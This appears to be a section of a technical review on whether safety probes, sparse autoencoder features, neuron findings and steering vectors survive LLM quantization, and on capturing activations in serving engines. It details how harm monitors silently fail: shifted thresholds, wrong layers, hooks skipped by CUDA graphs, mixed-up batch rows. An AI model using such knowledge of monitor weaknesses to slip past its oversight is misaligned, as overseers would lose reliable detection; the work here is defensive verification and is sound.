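Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a cell passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but recovery was close to complete. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation instead, so the gain comes from matching the two models prompt by prompt.

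The modifications Duan names in this test are fine-tunes. Among quantized models, realignment should help most where the software has rotated the residual stream, because the matrix then only has to undo the rotation. An unrestricted fit for a 4,096-entry vector needs at least 4,096 pairs, which a few long texts can supply if every token counts as a pair.

### Probes that read angles

Bakker and Louizos replace the activation itself with its angles to a set of example prompts, which they call anchors. If $a_i$ is the activation of anchor $i$, the probe's $i$-th input is

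$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert} .$$

The method is meant to move a probe between models whose activation vectors may differ in length. A "global" version joins the vectors from several layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

The control experiment loaded two Qwen2.5 models in NF4 and INT8 and tested frozen probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. The 315 training prompts also served as anchors, and another 135 prompts formed the test set. The table shows changes in AUC, in points. Its two single-layer columns are averages over six layers.

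| Model and format | Standard probe | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, INT8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, INT8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The 7B results match Duan's. The 3B results are more worrying, because Bakker and Louizos found that the loss came mainly from a single layer. If that layer accounted for the whole loss, its probe lost about 22 points under NF4 and 14 under INT8. A team whose only probe was at that layer would have a badly degraded monitor, even though the average loss across layers looks tolerable.

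The angles alone did little to prevent this loss, since the single-layer version lost nearly as much as the standard probe. Joining six layers probably helped because it reduces the influence of one bad layer. Checking this would require testing a standard probe on the same six joined layers.

Angles should have a clearer advantage when quantization software rotates the residual stream. A rotation shared by the activation and the anchors changes neither lengths nor dot products, so the angles stay the same. Angles between the joined vectors also stay the same, because each layer's part keeps its lengths and dot products. Multiplying all entries by one common factor doesn't change angles either, because the factor cancels, but rescaling channels by different factors can. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90° apart, but dividing their second entries by 4 reduces the angle to 28°.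 SmoothQuant rescales the normalised vectors in this way and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Anchors in the residual stream therefore still work after both SmoothQuant and a rotation, while anchors among the normalised vectors don't work after SmoothQuant.

The rotation cancels only if the anchors are also in the new coordinates. Bakker and Louizos normally keep the anchor activations from the original model, but most of these would be at roughly 90° to a rotated activation and carry almost no information. The operator would first have to run the anchor prompts through the quantized model, which again needs no labels. Recomputing the anchors by default is unwise, because after fine-tuning on 512 examples it increased the global probe's loss on Qwen2.5-3B from 3.3 to 5.8 points with QLoRA and from 3.6 to 6.5 with LoRA. Bakker and Louizos did not test a rotated model.

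### Danger recognition at three precisions

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents a property or because it represents the property differently. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested only for the first problem, since they refitted their measuring tool, the Jacobian lens, at every precision. The lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, and uses that estimate to translate an activation into words that the model is ready to produce later.

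For each prompt, the researchers took the 100 top-ranked words at every layer just before the model began its answer. They counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal" and "harmful". The AUC below is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from 313 dangerous ones has a higher count than a randomly chosen prompt from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. INT4 here means NF4.

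| Model | BF16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 |

Quantizing to INT8 changed little. Quantizing to INT4 weakened danger recognition in the smallest model but strengthened it in the model whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that INT4's coarse rounding partly erased the edit.

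In that edited model, the relevant layers also changed, from layers 2 and 4 at BF16 to layers 10 and 12 at INT4. The researchers count a layer as relevant if its own AUC differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2. After quantization, a probe fixed at layer 4 might therefore read a layer that no longer contains the signal. The result is fragile because the best layer's AUC was only about 0.77 at BF16, so small changes could move layers across the cut-off. In the other five models, the relevant layers at BF16 and INT4 overlapped by at least 90%.

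INT4 also made compliance words, such as "sure" and "step", more typical of dangerous prompts in three of the Qwen models. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their own behavioural test doesn't support that. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in the 1.7B model and from 6.7% to 5.4% in the 8B model, and stayed at 4.8% in the 4B model.

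### A fixed threshold can fail while AUC stays the same

A deployed monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score reaches a threshold $T$. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed and the operator sets $T$ so that 1% of these prompts trigger an alarm. If a modification raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate becomes 3.4%. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.24%, but the monitor misses more harmful prompts. AUC doesn't change in either case because it depends only on the order of the scores.

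Quantization could plausibly cause such a shift. The rounding errors in the weights are the same for every prompt, so part of their effect is probably the same too. If they change the average activation by $\bar e$, the average score changes by $w^\top \bar e$.

Duan recorded recall, the share of positive examples that a probe catches, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but reports it by monitor and not by type of modification, so the figures don't isolate the effect of quantization. At the 1% rate, the median loss of recall was between 0.03 and 0.12, and two thirds of the cells behind those medians are fine-tunes. With at most about 150 benign test prompts, a 1% rate also amounts to only one or two false positives. Recall at a given false-positive rate assumes a threshold that fits the modified model, so it doesn't measure how the probe performs at its original threshold.

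Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, did hold the threshold fixed, set to flag 1% of benign prompts, but they tested new releases and training stages instead of quantization. All 18 of their comparisons would have met Duan's criteria, yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base model, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

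These updates change a model more than quantization normally does, so the drift after quantization is probably smaller. Numerical noise alone seems harmless. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of GPU, the activations differed at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. However, they cite a study in which a harm probe raised fewer alarms at a fixed threshold after pruning, a form of compression that sets some weights to zero. It is an open question where 4-bit quantization falls between these two cases.

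Realignment doesn't reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 cases. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with an orthogonal map. This is probably because regression predicts average values and so narrows the spread of the scores, which matters most at the extreme end, where the threshold lies. An orthogonal map preserves lengths, so it should narrow the spread less. Choosing a new threshold worked much better. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, recomputing the threshold from the new scores of 1,000 benign prompts brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

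### What to re-measure after quantizing

The published tests leave out several common deployments. Duan tested GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activations only on Qwen2.5-7B. None of the frozen-probe tests covers a rotated residual stream, FP8 or FP4 activations, or a quantized KV cache. Duan's 1.9% figure therefore can't be applied to a rotated model, where an uncorrected probe fails however small the rounding error. The figure also doesn't extend to other tools, and Duan notes elsewhere that quantization can damage sparse autoencoder features even when perplexity stays stable.

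The first thing to check is whether the full-precision and quantized models use the same coordinates at the probe's layer. Running a few prompts through both and comparing the activations there takes minutes, and a cosine similarity near zero points to a rotation or to a hook on the wrong tensor.

The false-positive rate comes next. If the threshold should flag 1% of benign prompts, 1,000 stored prompts will give about 10 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 3. That is enough to notice a doubling but not a rise from 1% to 1.3%. A check by Shire and Kim makes better use of the same prompts by looking at all the scores. It compares the tails of two normal distributions:

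$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)} ,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it, and $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across the layers of their first-phase models, it caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUC limits caught 2%.

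After resetting the threshold, the team still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the monitor catches. It should measure this separately for each monitor and layer in use, because the loss on Qwen2.5-3B would not have shown up in an average. Monitors that read the model's answers also need their own test. In a comparison of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the response lost 0.082 AUC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030.

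The full-precision and quantized models should run in the same engine with the same batch size. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), changing only the engine, the batch or the kernel flipped 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions made by two models. Every 4-bit effect was larger than that, but a small 8-bit effect could be confused with the effect of such a change.

The model's behaviour also needs retesting, since a working probe doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses what it used to. Duan's probes on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B barely changed under 4-bit quantization. However, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that INT4 lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B by 17.8% on a medical safety test, although its accuracy on medical questions held up best.

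If the old probe still performs poorly, the team can train a new one on the quantized model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) does this for three NF4 models of seven to eight billion parameters and finds that a linear probe can separate true from hallucinated answers. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe prompts on a 4-bit Qwen2.5-32B and reached an AUC of 0.931, higher than on the study's three other base models, which ran in 16 bits.

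## Do sparse autoencoder features, neuron findings and steering vectors survive quantization?

Steering vectors, like linear probes, largely survive ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Nearly all sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also survive 8-bit rounding, but in the most direct test so far, only about one in eight survived at 4 bits. That test used cruder rounding than deployed 4-bit models do, so the loss in deployed models is probably smaller. The published results for individual neurons are counts, which can't establish whether the same neurons still have the same functions.

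### Following features through rounding

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, changed only the model's weights and held everything else fixed. The full-precision and the rounded model read the same tokens from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and the same frozen SAE encoded the residual stream of both. If feature $j$ has the activation $x_t$ on token $t$ in the full-precision model and $y_t$ in the rounded one, its stability is the correlation

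$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y} ,$$

where the covariance and the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ run over all the tokens.

A feature counts as surviving if its correlation $c_j$ exceeds 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Comparing the full-precision model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, so the procedure itself adds no noise.

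The table covers layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small research model.

| Weights | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Blurred | Damaged | Pythia-70M: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| INT7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| INT6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
| INT5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| INT4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

Down to 6 bits, rounding blurs Gemma's features without destroying any. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature, the noise has about half the feature's standard deviation at a correlation of 0.9, and 1.7 times the feature's standard deviation at a correlation of 0.5. The blurred features therefore range from still quite usable to mostly noise. The shares also depend on the cut-off. For Pythia at INT6, 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95.

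Feature survival depends even more on the layer. At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of the features survived INT6, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. At INT5 the figures were 94.7% and 38.0%. Errors from each layer's rounded weights probably accumulate through the model, though two layers are too few to establish that. Gemma's figures come from a single layer, so an operator with an SAE at another depth can't rely on them.

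### Strong features survive

The best single predictor of whether a feature survives is its peak, the highest activation it reaches in the full-precision model. When Duan sorted Gemma's features into quarters by peak, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter survived INT6, compared with 92% in the highest. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. A logistic regression on four full-precision statistics, including the peak, predicted which features would survive with an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma and 0.92 on Pythia. An operator could therefore list the features at risk before quantizing the model.

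The SAE's encoder may explain why. For each feature, it computes $w\cdot h + b$ and outputs zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. Rounding error in $h$ shifts that result. If the shift is about 1, a feature that reaches 30 hardly changes, but one that never exceeds 2 may stop firing on tokens where it used to fire, or start firing on others.

At a given signal strength, rare features survived quantization better than common ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found a similar pattern after pruning. When the Wanda method removed 30% of Gemma-2-2B's weights, 87% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 55% of the most common fifth. Duan also pruned Gemma and Pythia until their perplexity roughly matched that of INT6. Pruning and quantization harmed nearly the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the damage from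 each. The damage seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method.

This is only partly reassuring for safety monitoring. Duan counted a feature as active only if it fired on more than one token in a thousand, which excluded 9,240 of the 16,384 features in Gemma's SAE. A feature for weapon-making instructions, for example, would rarely fire on Wikipedia text, so it may well be among the excluded features.

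### The perplexity result rests on an odd baseline

The study's main finding is that perplexity can improve while features degrade. At INT7, Gemma's perplexity fell by 5.6% while 18.7% of its features blurred. If this holds generally, a team that checks only perplexity could approve a quantized model whose features no longer match its interpretability tools.

However, the full-precision Gemma model started from a perplexity of 458.5, which makes it about as uncertain as a random choice among 458 tokens. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists 8.71 for the unpruned Gemma-2-2B on WikiText-2. Even Pythia-70M, with about a thirtieth of Gemma's parameters, reached 67.8 in Duan's test. The two models use different tokenizers, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but that can't plausibly explain why the larger model's is almost seven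 times higher.

Duan attributes the high value to context resets, because the test split the text into 256-token blocks and the model processed each block without the text before it. A second test used overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, which gave almost every scored token at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text. The baseline fell to 46.4, still more than five times the published figure, so short context can't be the whole explanation. Borobia and colleagues got 410 for the same model, called it anomalously high, and also suspected the context length.

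A missing start token may be the cause. Gemma models expect this token at the beginning of every text, and attention heads can use it to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, a guide to fine-tuning these models, calls adding the token the most important precaution. Duan's procedure joins the text into one long stream and then cuts it into blocks, so unless the software adds the token to each block, at most the first block has one. Rerunning the baseline with the token in place would test this guess in minutes.

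Whatever caused the improvement at INT7, we can infer little from it about a model that works normally. It was reproducible, appearing in all five random subsets of the text and with the longer windows, where INT6 improved perplexity too. But a model that is confidently wrong can lower its perplexity just by becoming less confident, and rounding noise might have that effect. On Pythia, whose baseline is plausible for such a small model, perplexity rose by 1.0% at INT8, 2.3% at INT7 and 14.7% at INT6. The Pythia results still support the weaker claim that features can blur even when perplexity rises too little to worry most engineers. At INT7, 13.7% of the features had blurred.

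The anomaly may also affect the feature results. Duan measured Gemma's features on the same 256-token blocks, and the test with longer windows didn't include the SAE. If the model was processing those blocks abnormally, its activations may have differed from those the SAE was trained on, and the survival rates in normal use could be higher or lower. Pythia's similar decline suggests the general pattern is real but doesn't confirm the figures for Gemma.

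### From simulated rounding to deployed models

Duan simulated quantization by rounding the weights and storing the results as ordinary floating-point numbers. This matters little for weight-only quantization, because a serving engine also converts the quantized weights back to floating point before multiplying. A bigger limitation is that Duan used round-to-nearest with only one scale per output channel, so 2,304 weights share a scale in the matrices that read Gemma's residual stream. At 4 bits, the average error was 21% of the average weight, and Pythia's perplexity rose by 371%, which is too much for the model to be deployed. NF4 instead uses a separate scale for each small block of weights, and GPTQ and AWQ use sample activations to choose how to round.

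Pruning preserved more features when the method, Wanda, took activations into account in choosing which weights to remove. At 30% sparsity, Borobia and colleagues matched 79% of Gemma-2-2B's features after Wanda and 21% after removing the smallest weights. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 67% and 52%. They trained a new SAE on each pruned model and looked for matching directions, so these percentages aren't comparable with Duan's. By analogy, GPTQ and AWQ should preserve more features than round-to-nearest at the same number of bits, but neither study tested this.

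Correlation also misses a uniform change in a feature's strength. If a feature fires on the same tokens at half its former strength, $c_j$ is still 1, although a monitor with a fixed threshold on that feature would not trigger. The check is easy to extend because Duan's software already keeps five running sums per feature (of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$), which also give the slope of $y$ against $x$, here 0.5. An operator can run the extended check on the deployed model with stored, unlabelled text.

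A low correlation also doesn't show that the model has lost a concept. The concept may have moved to a slightly different direction, where a retrained SAE would find it. Duan ran no causal test, such as switching a feature off and measuring the effect on the output. Borobia and colleagues ran this test for pruning and found that the 100 best-preserved and 100 worst-preserved features influenced the output about equally. A survival rate of 51% therefore doesn't show whether the features that most affect the output survived.

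### Neuron studies compare counts

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) studied MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, at 16 bits and in the INT8 and NF4 formats of the bitsandbytes library. Quantization hardly changed the number of dead neurons, which are neurons whose activations stay at or near zero on every text in a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of the neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

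They also counted salient neurons, those that contribute most to the model's answers. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and kept those that scored above 80% of the maximum.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
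| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad see a trend in which quantization spreads the work over more neurons in small models and over fewer in large ones. The evidence is thin, since they tested five models and one of them, Llama-2-7B, breaks the pattern. In the more striking 4-bit result for Mistral, the count fell by 374, and 371 of that drop came from the first layer, which went from 513 to 142.

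Quantization to 4 bits had opposite effects on neuron redundancy in the two models tested. The number of redundant neuron pairs, those whose activations correlate above 0.8, fell from 907,352 to 781,583 in Phi-2 and rose from 21,644 to 23,315 in Llama-2-7B.

Singh and Sajjad conclude that they saw no drastic change that would discourage quantization. That is fair as a statement about totals, but two lists of 1,280 salient neurons could have none in common. A researcher who has found a neuron that responds to French text, for example, needs to know whether that same neuron still does so after quantization. Applying Duan's correlation to each neuron before and after quantization would answer this, and would be simpler than for features because it needs no SAE.

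### Steering vectors extracted at each precision

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters at 16 bits, INT8 and NF4. At each precision, they computed steering vectors from the same pairs of contrasting texts at one middle layer and added each vector at the last token position during generation. One vector made the output more positive or negative, and the other made the reasoning longer or shorter.

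The vectors from the different precisions were nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 (4° to 9° apart) and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4 (8° to 19° apart). Under NF4, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest similarities and Gemma-2-9B the highest.

Steering usually costs a model some of its other abilities. To compare these costs fairly, Bhandari and Wade matched the models by effect instead of by strength. They set a target effect from the 16-bit model, usually half of the largest effect it reached, and found the strength $\alpha^*$ at which each version of the model hit that target. The cost is the accuracy lost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

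$$\text{cost} = \text{accuracy}(0) - \text{accuracy}(\alpha^*) .$$

The table shows how many percentage points more (+) or less (−) sentiment steering cost after quantization, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
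| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to treat differences within 3 points as equivalent. The pooled INT8 result meets that standard, but the NF4 result doesn't. Steering caused a loss of only 2 to 5 points at 16 bits, so the NF4 interval still allows for a loss nearly twice as large. They present these results as descriptive because the pool they had planned for the formal test includes a fourth model and two more behaviours.

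Mistral's −8.0 seems to say that NF4 makes steering cheaper. The more likely reason is that the quantized model had less to lose. Without any steering, Mistral's GSM8K score was 54.5% at 16 bits, 48.0% at INT8 and 36.5% at NF4. The other models lost far less under NF4: 2.1 points for Llama, 3.4 for Qwen and 5.0 for Gemma. For Mistral, then, the choice of format did much more harm than the steering. (Mistral-7B also had the unusual drop in salient neurons at 4 bits, but no experiment connects the two.)

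The steering strength that produced the target sentiment also changed, to between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit value, with no consistent direction, so keeping the old strength would probably have a somewhat different effect. This can matter when the range of safe strengths is narrow. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of Mistral's reasoning, outputs were reliable only for strengths between −4 and 4. Beyond such limits, the models produced empty answers or kept generating until they hit the token limit. Quantization left these limits roughly unchanged, but the performance lost to length steering varied too much to compare. For Llama, the loss was 2.1 points at 16 bits and 23.1 at INT8, with a standard deviation of 32.7 between the INT8 runs.

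Bhandari and Wade steered each quantized model with a vector built on that same model. Their experiment therefore shows that an operator can build a working vector on a quantized model, but not whether a vector built at full precision would work as well there. It plausibly would, because even at the lowest cosine similarity between the two vectors, 0.945, the full-precision vector has 94.5% of its length along the quantized model's own. But it also has a perpendicular component 33% as long as the vector itself, and Bhandari and Wade didn't test what effect that has.

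### Moving a full-precision vector to a quantized model

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) made the missing comparison for one behaviour, toxic language, on two models of about two billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. The plain steering vector was the difference $\Delta$ between a model's average activations on 2,000 harmless comments and on 2,000 toxic ones. At full precision and strength 3, it reduced the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite.

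Makarov also studied a method that sorts the toxic activations into clusters and gives each cluster $i$ its own displacement $D_i$ towards the harmless activations. A token with activation $x$ then receives the push

$$d(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, D_i ,$$

where the weights $w_i(x)$ sum to one and favour the nearest clusters. If $p_i$ is the share of toxic activations in cluster $i$, Makarov proves that $\sum_i p_i D_i = \Delta$, however the method pairs the toxic clusters with the harmless ones. It follows that

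$$d(x) - \Delta = \sum_i \big(w_i(x) - p_i\big) D_i ,$$

so the clustered method differs from the plain vector only to the extent that a token's weights differ from the cluster sizes. When the weights take the cluster sizes into account, the average push stays close to $\Delta$, and quantization should move both by a similar amount. In the measurements it did. With broad weights over the clusters, refitting on the NF4 model moved the average push by 11–13% of its length, about as much as it moved $\Delta$, and INT8 moved it by 2–3%.

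A shift of 11–13% is modest. It is two to four times as large as the shift from reseeding the clustering or refitting on 80% of the comments, but an entirely new sample of comments would move the vector much further than an 80% subsample does. Makarov estimates that the shift from 4-bit NF4 quantization is at most 1.5 times the shift from a new sample.

Makarov then steered the NF4 models with vectors transferred from full precision and, separately, with vectors refitted on the quantized model. For the plain vector and two clustered versions, the choice made no significant difference at any of three strengths. The 95% intervals rule out transfer adding more than 14% to the toxicity that remains after steering with the plain vector. At strength 3, that limit is about 0.004 on Gemma and 0.007 on Granite, which is tiny compared with the unsteered models' scores.

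For a third clustered version, which ignored the cluster sizes, refitting left more toxicity than transfer in four of six comparisons. That version is unstable even without quantization, since reseeding its clusters changes the average push by 12–29%. The most selective version, with 32 clusters and weights concentrated on the nearest ones, kept its advantage over the plain vector on the quantized models, leaving 29–46% less toxicity on Gemma and 56–60% less on Granite.

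Quantization also changed the unsteered models, as it did with Mistral. NF4 raised Granite's toxicity by 12% and Gemma's by 8%, though the increase for Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even if an operator transfers a steering vector successfully, the steered model can be more toxic than it was before quantization, because its baseline toxicity is higher.

Both steering studies used bitsandbytes, whose INT8 mode rounds most activation channels to 8 bits as well as the weights. The INT8 results therefore include some activation rounding, even though Bhandari and Wade describe the format as weight-only. Neither study covers GPTQ, AWQ, FP8 or FP4 activations, or models with a rotated residual stream.

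### Why probes look sturdier than features

At 8 bits, 99% of Gemma's features survived and the performance of frozen probes barely changed. The feature and probe results conflict at 4 bits, where only 12% of the features survived but almost no probe lost much AUC.

Differences in rounding probably explain part of the gap. The 4-bit probe tests used NF4, GPTQ and AWQ, while the feature test used round-to-nearest with long rows of weights sharing a scale. Both included Gemma-2-2B, but the probe tests used an instruction-tuned model in NF4 and the feature test used a base model with simple INT4 rounding, so the tool, the rounding and the model all differ. Makarov found that NF4 moves the average activations of Gemma and Granite by 7–11%, but no comparable figure exists for Duan's INT4. Any estimate of how much the rounding contributes is therefore conjecture, supported mainly by the analogy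 with pruning methods.

The two measures also differ in strictness. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.983. Now suppose rounding adds independent noise whose standard deviation is half that of the scores within each group. Within either group, the old and new scores correlate at 0.89, which would fail Duan's test for survival, but the AUC only falls to 0.971. The AUC stays high as long as the two groups remain well separated, while a correlation of 0.9 requires the score to keep tracking smaller differences between individual tokens. No study has checked whether real rounding errors behave like this noise along a probe's direction.

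Selection also matters. A developer picks a property that the model represents clearly, trains the probe on labelled examples and discards it if it works badly, whereas Duan's percentages include every active feature, however weak. Tests show that strong features survive far better than weak ones. It is reasonable to infer that a good probe's direction behaves like a strong feature, but nobody has measured this. Steering vectors may benefit similarly, because averaging over many texts cancels much of the noise that varies between them.

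*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studies small quantized models that still use rare words they can no longer define. It suggests that a model may still retrieve a single blurred feature, but that combinations of many features, which a definition requires, fail first. If each of ten features were independently right 95% of the time, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. If so, a probe for one property would keep working while an analysis that traces a chain of features through the model would fail. The paper leaves this to future work because testing it would require examining the model's internal representations.

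A single experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. A researcher would apply the same frozen probes and the same frozen SAE to two copies of Gemma-2-2B, one in NF4 and one with Duan's INT4 rounding, and start every text with the beginning-of-sequence token that the model expects. Scoring individual SAE features by AUC on the probes' labelled prompts would make the SAE and probe results directly comparable.

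## How can internals be read on live traffic, and at what cost?

An operator can read most internals on live traffic while slowing the model by only a few percent. To keep the slowdown that small, the reading code has to run on the GPU as part of the engine's recorded program and send little data to the host computer. An ordinary Python hook does neither, and on a serving engine it may capture nothing or capture another user's activations.

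### CUDA graphs bypass Python

A hook is a Python function, so it runs only when Python runs the layer it is attached to. Serving engines avoid running Python for every layer because launching kernels one by one can take longer than executing them. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup time, describes how the engine runs a dummy forward pass before accepting requests and records the kernels as a CUDA graph, with a separate graph for each batch size. The engine then replays the graph that fits the current batch instead of launching each kernel individually.

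A hook can therefore run on dummy data during the recording and never run again. It raises no error, so the only sign is that no activations arrive. Khatri avoids this by running Undercurrent in eager execution, without CUDA graphs.

Attaching the hook can also be a problem because vLLM often runs the model in a separate process from the script that sends the prompts, so the script has no model object to attach it to. Undercurrent and vLLM Hook both use an option that loads extra code into the model's process.

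Giving up CUDA graphs makes generation much slower. Yu and colleagues tested their capture tool, DMI-Lib, on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, using either its normal GPU-side capture or Python callbacks. The callbacks made each generation step 64% slower, compared with 5% for GPU-side capture. Nearly all of the callbacks' slowdown came from disturbing the computation rather than copying the data.

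DMI-Lib's normal version records a small kernel in the CUDA graph at each hook point. When the graph is replayed, these kernels run along with the model's own and copy the activations into a reserved buffer on the GPU. A background thread on the host empties the buffer while the GPU continues with the next tokens.

A recorded graph always runs the same kernels at the same memory addresses, so a tool can't skip a kernel for users it doesn't monitor. OrigaMI, the serving system by Blum and colleagues, keeps a table in a fixed buffer with one bit for each request-tool pair. The engine rewrites the table before every step, and each tool's kernel uses it to select which requests to process. To switch a tool off for everyone, OrigaMI disables its kernels in the existing graph, which takes microseconds. Restarting vLLM without the tool takes 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 70% of that time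 is spent recording new graphs.

A compromise is to cut the graph into segments and run Python between them. EasySteer, a steering tool for vLLM, does this for its more complex interventions, and Blum and colleagues report that it reduces throughput by up to 39%.

### Matching rows to users

Under continuous batching, the engine processes tokens from many requests together, and the mix changes from step to step. A tool that reads internals therefore has to work out at each step which request and token each row of the batch belongs to.

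Undercurrent gets this information from the engine's scheduler. For each request $j$, the scheduler knows the number of tokens it has already processed, $c_j$, and the number it will process in this step, $n_j$. The requests follow one another in the array, so request $j$ starts at row $o_j = n_1 + \dots + n_{j-1}$. Its rows then map to positions in the text as follows:

$$\text{row } o_j + i \;\rightarrow\; \text{position } c_j + i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, n_j - 1 .$$

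Positions count from zero. If the prompt has $P_j$ tokens, any position from $P_j$ upwards belongs to the answer.

Suppose request A has a 20-token prompt and the engine has already processed 22 tokens. Request B has just arrived with a 36-token prompt, and the engine has the first 32 tokens cached from an earlier request. The scheduler assigns one token to A and four to B, so the array has five rows.

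| Row | Request | Position in the text | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 22 | Third token of the answer |
| 1 | B | 32 | Prompt |
| 2 | B | 33 | Prompt |
| 3 | B | 34 | Prompt |
| 4 | B | 35 | Last token of the prompt |

A probe on the last prompt token must read row 4. In the next step, row 0 holds A's fourth answer token and row 1 holds B's first. If A has finished by then, B's token is in row 0 instead. A hook that always reads row 1 would get a token from the middle of B's prompt, then the first token of B's answer, and later perhaps a token from a third user.

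CUDA graphs complicate this further, because the engine records them only for certain batch sizes. If a batch has five rows and the nearest recorded size is eight, the engine pads the array to eight rows, and the tool must ignore the last three (rows 5 to 7, counting from 0).

Mixing up requests in a batch can attribute one user's alarm to another. Undercurrent stops with an error if the batch contains a request it has no record of. It also gives each request its own copy of the probe, so a running score can't carry over between users.

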